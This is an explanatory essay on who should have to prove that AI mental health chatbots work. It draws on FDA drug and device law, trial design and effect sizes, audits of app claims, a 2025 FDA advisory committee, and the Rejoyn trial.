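# Who Should Bear the Burden of Proof for the Claimed Benefits of AI

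## What the burden of proof is and where it falls now

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence for a claim, and to lose the point if the evidence falls short. Courts use it to settle cases in which neither side has convinced the judge. Regulators use it similarly. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. No equally settled rule covers AI products that promise to relieve anxiety or teach children algebra, but many people already use them. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* reported a 2026 poll in which about three in ten American adults under 30 said they had turned to a chatbot for mental or emotional health advice in the past year. The dispute is over who should have to show that such products help, how good the evidence must be, and whether people may buy the products before that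 evidence exists.

An October 2025 announcement illustrates how loose the present rules are. Lyra Health (2025), a US company that provides mental health care through employers, introduced what it called "the first clinical-grade AI experience for mental health care". The product is a chatbot for people with milder problems such as burnout, stress and poor sleep, with a system for spotting risky conversations and connecting those users with staff. Lyra Health's guide to the product, *The New Standard*, also describes the support as "safe, effective, and human".

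How much evidence Lyra needed before advertising its AI as "clinical-grade" depends on which body of law applies. The FDA reviews software as a medical device when the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Lyra's executives told the health news site Stat that they did not think FDA regulation applied to their chatbot. If they are right, Lyra did not have to give the FDA any evidence. Advertising law is formally stricter. Under the substantiation rule, a US seller must hold adequate evidence for a claim before making it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against sellers who mislead the public. But no one can say what evidence would support a claim unless the claim is definite. Robert Hart, who wrote *‘Clinical-grade AI’* for the technology site The Verge, asked Lyra to define the term and got no reply. George Horvath, a physician and law professor, told Hart that the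 term appears in no statute or regulation, and in no FDA document that Horvath could find.

"Effective" is easier to define. As evidence, Lyra cited 23 peer-reviewed studies of its care, which is built around sessions with human therapists. The company cited no results for the chatbot itself and said that its research on AI-centred care would continue.

### Four questions in one

The complaint that Lyra should have to prove its claim combines four questions. The first is who must produce the evidence, which is the burden of proof in the strict sense. The second is how strong the evidence must be, which is the standard of proof. The third is when the evidence is due, which may be before launch, by some date afterwards, or only when somebody asks for it. The fourth is what happens by default while the evidence is missing or unclear. The product may stay on the market, stay off the market, or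 stay on the market with some of its claims removed.

Lyra bears the burden of proof for the claims in its own advertising. The standard of proof depends on what the advertising means, and in principle the evidence is due before the advertisement runs. But nobody inspects the evidence at that point, and the product stays on sale by default unless an agency decides to step in. In practice, that default matters more than who bears the burden, what the standard is, or when the evidence is due.

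People can agree on who bears the burden and still want opposite things. The consumer group Public Citizen urged the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials before it lets any AI psychotherapy chatbot onto the market, according to the group's own publication Worst Pills, Best Pills. Parks (2025), in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, also places the duty on makers, who should show in some systematic way that their products are safe and give evidence-based advice. But Parks and five co-authors add that withholding these tools may be riskier than offering them, because many patients would otherwise get no care at all. (All six worked at the time for Unmind, which makes such a chatbot.)

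A hypothetical example helps show how much the default matters. Suppose a company builds Lantern, a chatbot for low mood, and tests it in a trial with 120 people. Lantern's users end up somewhat better off than the comparison group, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. A review panel has told the company in advance that it must supply the evidence, that the result must be too large to attribute to chance, and that the panel will decide on 1 March. On that date, the panel finds the trial inconclusive and asks for a bigger one, which will take two years.

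If Lantern stays off sale until it passes the trial, nobody can buy it for those two years, and if it works, some people go without help they could have had. If it stays on sale until it fails, anyone can buy it, and if it does nothing, buyers waste their money and may put off seeing a therapist. The trial, burden, standard and deadline are the same in both cases. The company has little reason to hurry while Lantern is on sale, but it loses revenue with every month of delay while Lantern is off sale.

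### What a trial can show

Whether Lantern's result should count as proof depends on the design of the trial. People tend to download an app for depression at a bad moment, and many of them would feel better a month later without it. Lyra Health states on its website that 9 in 10 members improve with care. That figure concerns its care in general, and it cannot alone separate the effect of the care from recovery that would have happened anyway. A randomised trial can separate them because researchers assign people by chance to get the product or a comparison, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the researchers can credit the difference to the product.

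Trials of depression treatments often use the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. Patients rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse depression. In Lantern's trial, again with invented numbers, sixty people get Lantern and sixty go on a waitlist, where they get nothing for four weeks and receive the product later. Both groups start at an average of 14. After four weeks, the Lantern group averages 11 and the waitlist group 12.5. Lantern's users improved by 3 points, but people who got nothing improved by 1.5, so only the remaining 1.5 points can be attributed to Lantern.

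To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers use the effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. With a standard deviation of 5, Lantern's effect size is 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.30. In a trial this small, the 95% margin of error runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. The panel called the trial inconclusive because that range includes zero. A trial would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30.

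If the trial instead used an active control, a comparison group that gets something plausible such as a self-help workbook, and that group ended at 11.5, the effect size would be 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10, even though Lantern's users did just as well. A buyer can use the larger figure to judge whether Lantern is better than nothing, and the smaller one to judge whether it is better than a cheap alternative. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from attention and the expectation of getting better, which a workbook also provides. Being on a waitlist may also keep people from trying something else.

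A maker who can choose the comparison therefore has a good reason to choose the waitlist, and research supports this concern. eMHIC's *Transdiagnostic Mental Health Apps Show Promise in Managing Depression and Anxiety* reports that a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many trials) called for more active controls because waitlists can inflate estimates. For conversational AI in particular, *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* describes a 2021 review of four meta-analyses that found effects were negligible or absent against active controls. One meta-analysis in the survey *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* covered 18 chatbot trials with a mixture of comparison groups and found an average effect on depression of 0.26 standard deviations, which is 1.3 points out of 27 using Lantern's standard deviation.

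All these figures describe efficacy, the effect under study conditions. Effectiveness, the effect in ordinary use, can be a good deal smaller. Trial participants have passed a screening and agreed to take part, and they often get reminders to open the app, which an ordinary user may open only twice. *Artificial intelligence and young people's mental health* (Randell, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI apps from the Australian youth mental health centre Orygen, reports experts' view that many apps in research studies never reach the public. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* also found a gap. Of 81 self-guided apps tested in controlled trials, only 42 were available to the public. The available apps had an average effect of 0.33 and the unavailable ones 0.45, a difference that could be due to chance, so strong results do not seem to be what gets an app into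 the stores. AI products also change quickly, so the results of a trial of one version may not apply to the next. OpenAI released five new versions of the model behind ChatGPT between July 2025 and April 2026, while the Orygen team was preparing its survey.

Makers hold plenty of data on ordinary use, but on its own that data cannot show whether a product benefits people. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that crash counts cannot rank two self-driving systems unless one also knows how far each drove and under what conditions. A chatbot's logs are similarly incomplete. They record who came back and perhaps how those people felt, but they include no comparison group of similar people who did not use the chatbot. Technical research does not help much either. For *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues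 (2026) reviewed 135 papers on mental health from the main archive of language-technology research. Half relied only on technical measures such as accuracy, and about half had no human evaluation.

### Audits of apps and their claims

Several teams have compared what makers of mental health apps claim with the evidence behind those claims. *Evaluating Characteristics and Quality of Mental Health Apps Available in App Stores* (Mehrotra, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), from India, is the most direct recent comparison. The team searched Google's and Apple's stores in late 2024 and examined 350 apps, about half of them from North America and Europe. The makers of 161 apps (46%) described the content as empirically supported. Only 38 apps (10.9%) had a reference to published research on the app itself, and for 24 of those the research was mostly about usability, acceptability or satisfaction.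 The other 14, or 4% of the sample, had research that might bear on whether users get better. The team recorded only what makers mentioned in the app or on its store page, so it will have missed studies they left out.

The gap between 46% and 10.9% partly reflects disagreement about what counts as evidence. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought, has a long record of successful trials, and 43% of the apps drew on it. A maker can argue that this record also supports an app that teaches the same exercises. The argument has some merit, since apps as a class do have trial support. *A meta-analysis of persuasive design, engagement, and efficacy in 92 RCTs* (2025), which covers 16,728 participants, found an average effect of 0.43 against comparison groups. But the argument only works if the app delivers the treatment.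 Among the seven apps with the worst scores for information quality, Mehrotra and colleagues found some that promised depression support or cognitive behavioural therapy and offered little beyond a journal or a habit tracker.

A British dataset gives similar results. *The Quality and Characteristics of Digital Mental Health Apps* (Zych, Bond and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews of 436 apps by ORCHA, a company that assesses health apps for the National Health Service and others. For 67.7% of the apps, the reviewers found signs that users accepted the app or felt some benefit, and for 27.1% they found no evidence. Thirty-two apps (7.3%) had a randomised trial. The reviews date from 2021 and early 2022 and the study excluded conversational agents, so it provides little evidence about today's chatbots. But ORCHA generally reviews the most downloaded apps first, so a fuller sample would be unlikely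 to look better. The evidence for the 22 apps that counted as medical devices was not much more reassuring. Five had a randomised trial and eight had no evidence.

The samples of AI apps are small. Randell and colleagues examined the 13 they found through app store searches in October 2025. The makers of all but one, the companion app Replika, claimed input from mental health experts or the use of established psychological techniques. Only Elomia had controlled-trial evidence in young people, and that evidence was weak. In one study the difference from the control group could have been due to chance, and in the other the participants also used a second program, so the benefit can't be attributed to Elomia alone. The other twelve apps may have trials in adults, which the team did not set out to count. KFF Health News found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's store in March 2026. The maker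 of one advertised it as "proven effective by researchers" and promised relief 2.3 times faster, but did not specify the comparison.

Older audits found much the same. MobiHealthNews' *Mental health apps plentiful, but few provide clinical research* reported on a study of 73 highly ranked apps from before the present generation of chatbots, in which 64% claimed to be effective and 44% used scientific language to support the claim. MedCity News added that about a third of the apps that used scientific language named techniques that no research had validated. A 2019 estimate put the share of commercial depression and anxiety apps with rigorous clinical studies at 4%. More recently, Chang (2026) reported on a review of 38 apps for women during and after pregnancy, of which three had peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness. The studies used different samples and definitions of evidence, so their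 figures do not show a trend, but the two largest recent audits both suggest that only a small minority of apps are backed by a randomised trial. An untested app may work well, but neither its users nor its maker can know whether it does.

### The alleged asymmetry

Critics see a double standard in this record. They argue that a company's claim of benefit is accepted on the strength of its marketing, while anyone who alleges harm must demonstrate it systematically. The psychiatrist John Torous told Congress in November 2025 that many AI tools come with claims of mental health benefit that the clinical evidence does not support (Torous, 2025). The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media complained in *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) that any company can describe its product as therapy or evidence-based care without regulatory consequence.

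In court and in research, the burden falls on those who suspect harm. Families who have sued OpenAI over suicides have to establish that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, which the company disputes. Researchers who suspect a danger build a formal test for it. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a team that put 29 chatbot apps through simulated suicidal crises and found that none met the standard the team had set beforehand. But sellers of wellness apps need no regulator's permission before they advertise benefits such as "immediate help during panic attacks", which the maker of one app in KFF's sample promises.

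The charge is more accurate about practice than about the law. Sellers already bear the legal burden of proof for their advertising claims, but no one checks those claims before the sale. Nevada, Illinois and California have also passed laws against describing chatbots as therapists. A spokesperson for the US health department told KFF Health News that makers of AI-based products must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before marketing them. That is true of products that count as medical devices, but most makers stay out of that category by using a disclaimer. For example, the privacy policy for the app OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat states that the app provides no diagnosis or treatment.

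One could also argue for treating the two kinds of claim differently. A finding of harm can cost a company damages or take a product away from people who like it, whereas a buyer who believes an unfounded claim of benefit may lose only the price of a subscription. Torous would reply that the buyer can lose more, since people who wrongly think they have had treatment may delay getting it. Claims of harm also sometimes rest on weak evidence. Press accounts of users who developed psychosis after long conversations with a chatbot describe individual cases, which are no better at establishing a cause than positive reviews in an app store.

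### Five views

There are five competing positions on whether and how to change these arrangements. Some people want regulators to treat AI therapy and tutoring like new drugs, so that makers must prove benefit in trials before release, as Public Citizen asked of the FDA. Others would hold makers only to what they claim, as in medical device and advertising law, so that a company would need evidence if it promised relief from depression but not if it promised only a pleasant chat. Supporters of a liability approach would let companies sell freely until critics can show harm, then make them pay for it. Supporters of provisional release would allow products out early if makers gather evidence while people use them. Randell and colleagues favour this approach partly because they think high-quality controlled trials fit badly with the pace of AI development. Others would leave it to schools,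 employers and insurers to demand proof, since they can refuse to buy untested products.

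## The view that makers must prove benefit before release

Some critics want AI therapy to follow the rule for new drugs, which companies cannot sell until they have shown in trials that the drugs work. Michael Abrams, a health researcher at Public Citizen, made this argument in November 2025 in his *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*. He warned that AI products for mental illness may "drain the pockets, autonomy and spirit" of people whose condition makes them especially vulnerable. He also said that the FDA's role is "principally to judge safety and effectiveness", and that innovation is the job of research agencies, universities and manufacturers.

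Patients are badly placed to judge whether a product helps them, because depression and stress come and go without treatment. Zuckerman (2025) said in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* that many patients get better or worse "for reasons that are completely unrelated to the device ...". Zuckerman is a former therapist who runs the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit think tank. She also rejected the reply that people who cannot afford a therapist have nothing to lose, saying that their situation "does not mean that anything is better than nothing".

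The maker is much better placed to find out whether an AI product delivers its claimed benefits. It collects the revenue, keeps the usage records and decides which version each user gets, so it can run a randomised trial on new users. Once the product is selling, the maker has little reason to run one. Banning sales until the maker proves the benefits would give it a reason.

### From safety to effectiveness

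US drug law arrived at this rule in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture as a medicine. It killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test it first. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 therefore required makers to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. They still did not have to show that the drug worked, and an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

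The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug prices and exaggerated claims. The scandal was about safety, not effectiveness, but it gave his stalled bill the votes it needed. The 1962 amendments required companies to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. They also reversed the default, so a new drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it.

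FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives drug companies the statutory definition of substantial evidence. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and those experts must be able to conclude fairly that the drug will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have". A maker must therefore prove what it claims for a drug before the first sale.

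An adequate and well-controlled trial can separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. The company writes down in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. It chooses a comparison group and assigns patients to groups in a way that limits bias, usually at random. Where possible, it keeps patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment. It then measures the outcome reliably and follows up as many participants as it can, because a trial that loses too many may not count.

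The FDA accepts several kinds of comparison, including no treatment, so a waitlist does not automatically disqualify a trial. But the FDA says a trial may be too weak to count if, for example, many patients work out which treatment they are getting and the outcome is open to bias once they know. A waitlist trial of a chatbot would have this problem because everyone on the waitlist knows they are on it, and patients rate their own symptoms on the PHQ-9.

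The effect must also be large enough to matter to patients. A bigger trial of the hypothetical chatbot Lantern could rule out chance as the explanation for its 1.5-point advantage over a waitlist, but that advantage could still be too small. The FDA may still reject a drug that passes this test, because it then weighs the benefit against the risks.

### The review of drugs already on sale

Congress also applied the 1962 standard to older drugs, which created a natural test of what happens when makers don't have to prove benefit. Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA had let several thousand products onto the market on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess whether they worked. The academy's expert panels collected the makers' evidence, searched the medical literature, and rated each claim on each label on a scale from effective to ineffective.

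The FDA took far longer to act on the ratings than the panels had taken to produce them. By 1984 it had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051, about three in ten, as not effective, with 167 still pending. Companies had promoted the ineffective drugs and doctors had prescribed them, often for many years, and that experience had not removed them from the market.

One example is Panalba, which Upjohn sold as a combination of two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin. It was among the company's most successful products, but reviewers found no adequate evidence that it worked better than tetracycline alone, and novobiocin had side effects. Upjohn fought the FDA's attempt to take it off the market, citing how widely doctors used it. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success was not substantial evidence of effectiveness. The same reasoning would apply to a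 chatbot maker that cites downloads and five-star reviews as evidence of benefit.

The 31% figure may include some drugs that worked, because "not effective" meant that the maker lacked substantial evidence for its claims. Other rejected drugs, like Panalba, contained an ingredient that worked well alone. About two-thirds of the products passed, and all of these useful drugs would have had to wait for their trials if the 1962 rule had applied from 1938. The review measures how often sellers and doctors were wrong about benefit when no one checked, but not whether checking would have been worth the delay.

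The FDA's review of older drugs also shows how hard it is to require proof of benefit once products are on sale. Most of the drugs stayed on the market during the review, and in 1972 a federal court ordered the agency to speed up after the American Public Health Association sued. A premarket rule for AI therapy would face a similar backlog, because dozens of such apps are already available.

### One trial or two

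The statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, which the FDA took to mean two trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a closely related disease. Approval based on one trial has since become common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued the studies linked to every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of studies per approval fell to one in 2017.

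In February 2026, two senior FDA officials made the practice a declared policy. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that the agency's new default would be one sound trial with confirmatory evidence. Makary was the FDA commissioner at the time but had left by July. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that certain policies Makary had published in medical journals were not official, according to *This Week at FDA*, a RAPS news column for regulatory professionals.

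The one-trial default does not depend on the article, however, because the FDA had put it into draft guidance in June and invited public comment until 22 September. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm analysis, concludes that under the draft the FDA could have to justify any demand for a second trial. Guidance is not binding, and the statute has not changed. But requiring AI therapy to meet "the drug standard" of two trials would hold it to a standard that many new drugs no longer meet.

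One reason for a second trial is that an ineffective product is much less likely to pass two trials by chance than one. At the usual threshold, a product that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept these figures but argue that modern drug developers rarely test inert substances, because they can trace a drug's action through laboratory work and blood tests before the main trial begins.

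The second trial adds more when fewer of the tested products work. Suppose companies test 1,000 chatbots, of which 100 work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If approval requires one trial, 80 chatbots that work pass along with about 22 useless ones, so more than a fifth of the approved products are useless. If it requires two, 64 that work pass and, on average, fewer than one useless one, but 16 more chatbots that work are rejected. If 500 of the 1,000 work, only about 3% of the approved products are useless even with a single trial.

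Nobody knows which of these examples AI therapy more closely resembles. Makers can cite the record of cognitive behavioural therapy to support the second. But Prasad and Makary list circumstances in which the FDA may still ask for more than one trial, and a chatbot for depression seems to fit two of them. One is a "nonspecific mechanism of action", because a user may benefit from the exercises, from the attention or from expecting to feel better. The other is a short-term or labile (quick to change) outcome, which fairly describes mood scores after four weeks. Public Citizen's demand for two trials is therefore easier to defend for chatbots than for many new drugs.

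But a second trial cannot correct a flaw it shares with the first. As the two officials point out, even four trials can mislead if the comparison group is poor. Two trials that compared Lantern with a waitlist would both overstate its benefit.

Better comparisons make trials more expensive. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for one pivotal drug trial, enough to bankrupt most app companies. A chatbot trial should cost far less, since participants can enrol and answer questionnaires on their phones and there is no drug to manufacture or administer. But the number of participants it needs depends heavily on the comparison. Lantern's trial would need about 3,100 people to compare it with a workbook and about 350 to compare it with a waitlist. Requiring a serious comparator can therefore add much more to the cost than requiring a second trial.

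### What critics ask of AI therapy

Public Citizen wants both. Its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, suggests the two trials might compare a chatbot with licensed therapists or with drug treatment. The suggestion leaves open whether the chatbot has to beat the therapist or only match one. If it must do better, a cheap chatbot that works nearly as well as weekly therapy fails. If a match is enough, the company can run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a product is worse than an established treatment by more than a margin fixed in advance. The FDA warns drug companies that two treatments can produce similar results in such a trial because both worked or because neither did. A third group on a waitlist or a sham product would help distinguish these cases but add to the trial's cost.

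In his testimony, Abrams asked for trials, software reviews, rules for human supervision, and data on how a chatbot's responses change over time. He also wanted the FDA to put such products in its highest risk class by default. He would not allow autonomous therapy chatbots for children with serious mental illness until one had proved safe and effective in adults, and perhaps not even then.

Zuckerman concentrated on the 510(k) route, which can let a device avoid the trial if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. She argued that this route should be closed to AI therapy because no regulated product is similar enough. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), the briefing paper for the November meeting, supports her on that point. It counts more than 1,200 authorised AI-enabled devices and none for mental health. Zuckerman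 would accept the FDA's other routes only if they required randomised trials, since many devices are now authorised on the basis of studies with no control group.

For digital mental health products that do come under review, FDA staff already prefer the kind of trial she wants. The FDA says such trials typically assign people at random to the product or to a sham or active control, because people in behavioural studies respond so strongly to placebos. A good sham takes up as much of people's time as the real product and matches it in everything else except the therapeutic part. A sham chatbot, for example, might chat pleasantly but teach no techniques. But if friendly conversation is part of the treatment, this comparison would understate how much the real chatbot helps people.

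Abrams complained that the FDA does not always hold to a high standard. He cited a computer game for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that the agency had authorised, although in his view it did little or nothing for most symptoms. His example should also concern others who want proof before release, because a premarket rule is only as good as the evidence the regulator accepts. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records his warning during questions that once the agency has authorised an autonomous chatbot, the company may use that decision to defend itself against people it has harmed.

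### The advisory committee of November 2025

The committee met online on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI products that diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. Its chair, the cardiologist Ami Bhatt, ruled general-purpose chatbots out of scope at the start. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical cases the agency put to the members. In the first, an adult with major depression keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software, and a health care provider prescribes a chatbot for the patient to use alone at home.

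Members thought such a product could reach people who now get no therapy, especially in rural areas, but they wanted rigorous evidence first. According to the FDA's minutes, they supported "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". The summary issued within a day of the meeting is milder and records only a feeling that waitlists "may not be ideal". John Torous, the psychiatrist who testified to Congress later that month, sat on the committee and raised the same worry about existing research with Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products for insurers and employers. She agreed the concern was valid and offered him her results broken down by type of control group.

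The members also wanted trials to look beyond the PHQ-9 and measure functional outcomes, meaning how well people manage in daily life. A person's symptom score can fall by a few points while they remain unable to work. The request had support beyond the industry's critics. In the FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), Rebecca Haigler, whose consulting firm represents investors in behavioural health, also called for functional measures and for long-term tracking of crises, emergency visits and returns to work. The committee added that trials should exclude as few people as possible, report how often the chatbot misses a sign of danger, and begin under a clinician's supervision.

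The hypothetical maker then wanted to sell its chatbot over the counter. Members would consider this only for people with mild depression whose diagnosis the product could verify, and they wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use, along with long-term safety data. A version that would diagnose depression in people who had never seen a clinician worried them more. It would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, and the committee doubted that current AI could do this reliably. Such a product would need extensive randomised trials and close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses. A version that diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness would face the strictest requirements. Members also wanted independent investigators to run the trials, which would limit a maker's freedom to choose a comparison that favours its product.

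For patients aged 21 and under, the committee asked for large paediatric trials involving child mental health specialists, and for continuous supervision by a clinician. It was strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter use in this group.

The advice does not bind the FDA, and the published accounts contain no recommended number of trials. The advice supports requiring proof before release for products that claim to treat depression, but it is less strict than Public Citizen's position because the committee matched the evidence to the risk of each use, whereas Abrams would start every such product in the top risk class.

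### Software that changes and firms that are small

A drug company can sell the same compound for decades after its trial, but a chatbot maker may change its product every few weeks, and sometimes the supplier changes the underlying model. Zuckerman asked how anyone could study long-term outcomes for devices that "change from week to week". She raised this as a reason for caution, but a maker could use it to argue that long trials are pointless.

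Freezing the product during the trial solves part of the problem. For later changes, the FDA already has the predetermined change control plan. The company lists the updates it expects to make, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product, so those updates don't each need a new application. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, told the committee that any new therapeutic strategy should have its own trial. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built the therapy chatbot Therabot, preferred that developers test their systems continually while the FDA audits the process.

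These proposals can work together if someone can tell a minor update from a new treatment. Correcting a crisis line's phone number needs no trial. Replacing the underlying model is much harder to classify, because it can alter every reply the chatbot gives. A strict rule would require a new trial for that change, giving companies good reason to keep an older model that had passed. The trial evidence would still apply to the product, but patients could be left with a worse chatbot.

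Drug law is also a less useful model for AI tutors. Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, but no federal agency approves teaching software before sale. Requiring makers to prove the benefit of AI tutors before release would therefore take a new law and a regulator to enforce it.

Small firms told the committee that they struggle even with the present system. Jeffrey Cooper, head of the software company CooperSoft, said the regulatory and financial hurdles were high. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi screens for depression by analysing voices, complained that reviews were long and payment afterwards was uncertain. Both mainly asked for a faster and more predictable process. Cooper wanted lower fees and clearer evidence requirements, which the FDA could grant without accepting weaker trials. Public Citizen's proposal that Congress fund the agency's reviewers directly,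 so that they depend less on industry fees, might help small companies too.

Companies would still have to pay for the trial, which would favour large ones unless public funders or groups of firms shared the cost. Zuckerman acknowledged that the FDA also lacks the staff to police every chatbot. A company that finds the medical route too slow or expensive can still sell its product as a wellness app. Haigler asked the FDA to make the medical route clearer so that companies would not default to the wellness one.

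## The view that makers must prove only what they claim

Supporters of a claims-based duty think companies should be free to choose the wellness route over the medical one, as long as they can prove whatever they promise. Each company then sets its own burden of proof through the claims in its labels and advertisements. US law on medical devices and advertising already works largely this way, though critics worry about giving companies that choice.

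The maker of Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot for low mood, could sell it as a treatment for depression or as company on stressful days. Only the first promise would require a trial with hundreds of participants. If the maker believes Lantern works, it has a reason to pay for the trial, because it could then make a promise that rivals without a trial could not. If it has doubts, it can promise less. A two-person firm that sells a mood diary would not need a trial before saying the diary records moods. Adults could still buy untested products, as long as nobody misled them about what they were buying.

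A stricter rule can also keep true information from the public. *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, gives the example of breakfast cereals. Advertisements with health information led rival brands to compete on health too, and the public learned more about food. The information offered a large benefit if true and carried little risk if false. A false promise to treat depression is riskier than one about cereal, so the same weighing would justify requiring more evidence from Lantern's maker.

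The argument works only if buyers notice the difference between large and small promises, and if someone stops companies from making large promises without evidence.

### What device law requires

Congress defined a medical device's effectiveness by its maker's claims, as it had done for drugs. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, experts must be able to conclude that a device will do what its maker says it will do, for the people and conditions on the label.

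The standard of proof for devices is more flexible than for drugs. The maker must provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. For effectiveness, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines this as valid scientific evidence that the device will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. That evidence should come mainly from well-controlled studies, but the FDA may accept partly controlled studies, well-documented case histories or substantial experience with a product already on sale. It does not accept isolated case reports or unsupported opinions. The maker bears the burden of proof and must make sure that the evidence exists and supply it to the agency.

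How much the FDA checks before sale depends on the device's risk class. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, sound manufacturing and honest labelling. For class II, the FDA adds special controls for that type of device, which may include clinical data or monitoring after sale. A device goes into class III if the agency does not know that those controls would be enough and the device supports life, is important for preventing serious harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk.

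A class III device normally needs premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the maker must show that its own device is safe and effective. A maker with a new kind of device of low or moderate risk can instead request De Novo classification. If the maker shows that general or special controls are sufficient, the FDA creates a new device type in class I or II. Later companies can then use the 510(k) route and show that their product is substantially equivalent to the earlier one, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device the agency finds not substantially equivalent goes into class III.

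Zuckerman wanted to bar AI therapy from the 510(k) route. The route's defenders argue, in a paper on the FDA Law Blog, that it makes review efficient and predictable while still ensuring that moderate-risk devices are safe and effective. Mental health apps are a useful test of both positions, because the FDA has written special controls for them and has cleared several.

The first was reSET, an app for people in outpatient treatment for substance use disorders, which went through De Novo review in 2017. The FDA created a class II device type for it, the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders". The regulation, as published on FindLaw, limits the type to prescription products that patients use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The maker must supply clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy and validate the model as the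 device delivers it. It must also test and document the software. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.5801*, labels must warn that the app is neither a standalone therapy nor a substitute for medication, and the doctor's label must summarise the clinical testing.

The FDA regards an app that doesn't work as a danger in itself. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a set of slides for the November 2025 advisory committee, lists ineffective treatment that lets a condition worsen as a risk of these devices. Clinical data are the main safeguard against this risk. FDA staff prefer randomised trials, but the regulation does not specify a number of trials or a type of comparison group, and it does not require the product to succeed on its main outcome.

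### Rejoyn and Motivista

The FDA's clearance of Rejoyn in March 2024 shows how much room that leaves. Rejoyn is a prescription app from the drug company Otsuka for adults with major depression who already take an antidepressant. Over six weeks, patients complete 18 sessions of a memory exercise that uses pictures of faces showing emotion, and 18 short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The FDA (2024) published Otsuka's summary of the evidence with the clearance letter.

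Otsuka tested Rejoyn in a more demanding trial than most mental health apps undergo. It randomly assigned 386 adults to use Rejoyn or a sham app. The sham app took the same amount of time and included a memory exercise using shapes, but no therapy lessons. Patients did not know which hypothesis the researchers were testing. The main outcome was the change after six weeks in scores on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which an assessor uses to rate depression from 0 to 60. Patients started at about 28.

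The main analysis covered the 354 people who completed at least one session and were assessed both at the start and afterwards. Rejoyn users improved by 9.03 points and sham users by 7.25, a difference of 1.78. If Rejoyn were no better than the sham, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 5.7% of the time (p = 0.0568). Otsuka had set the threshold at 4.9% in advance, so the trial missed its main endpoint. The effect size, calculated from the margin of error, is about 0.2.

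Otsuka also reported an analysis of all 386 participants, in which the difference was 2.12 points (p = 0.0211). It had named the narrower analysis as its main one, though statisticians often prefer to include everyone because leaving people out can make the groups less alike. A company that can choose between two analyses after seeing both has two chances to pass. At least 19 of the 32 additional people also lacked a required assessment, so the analysts had to estimate the missing results statistically.

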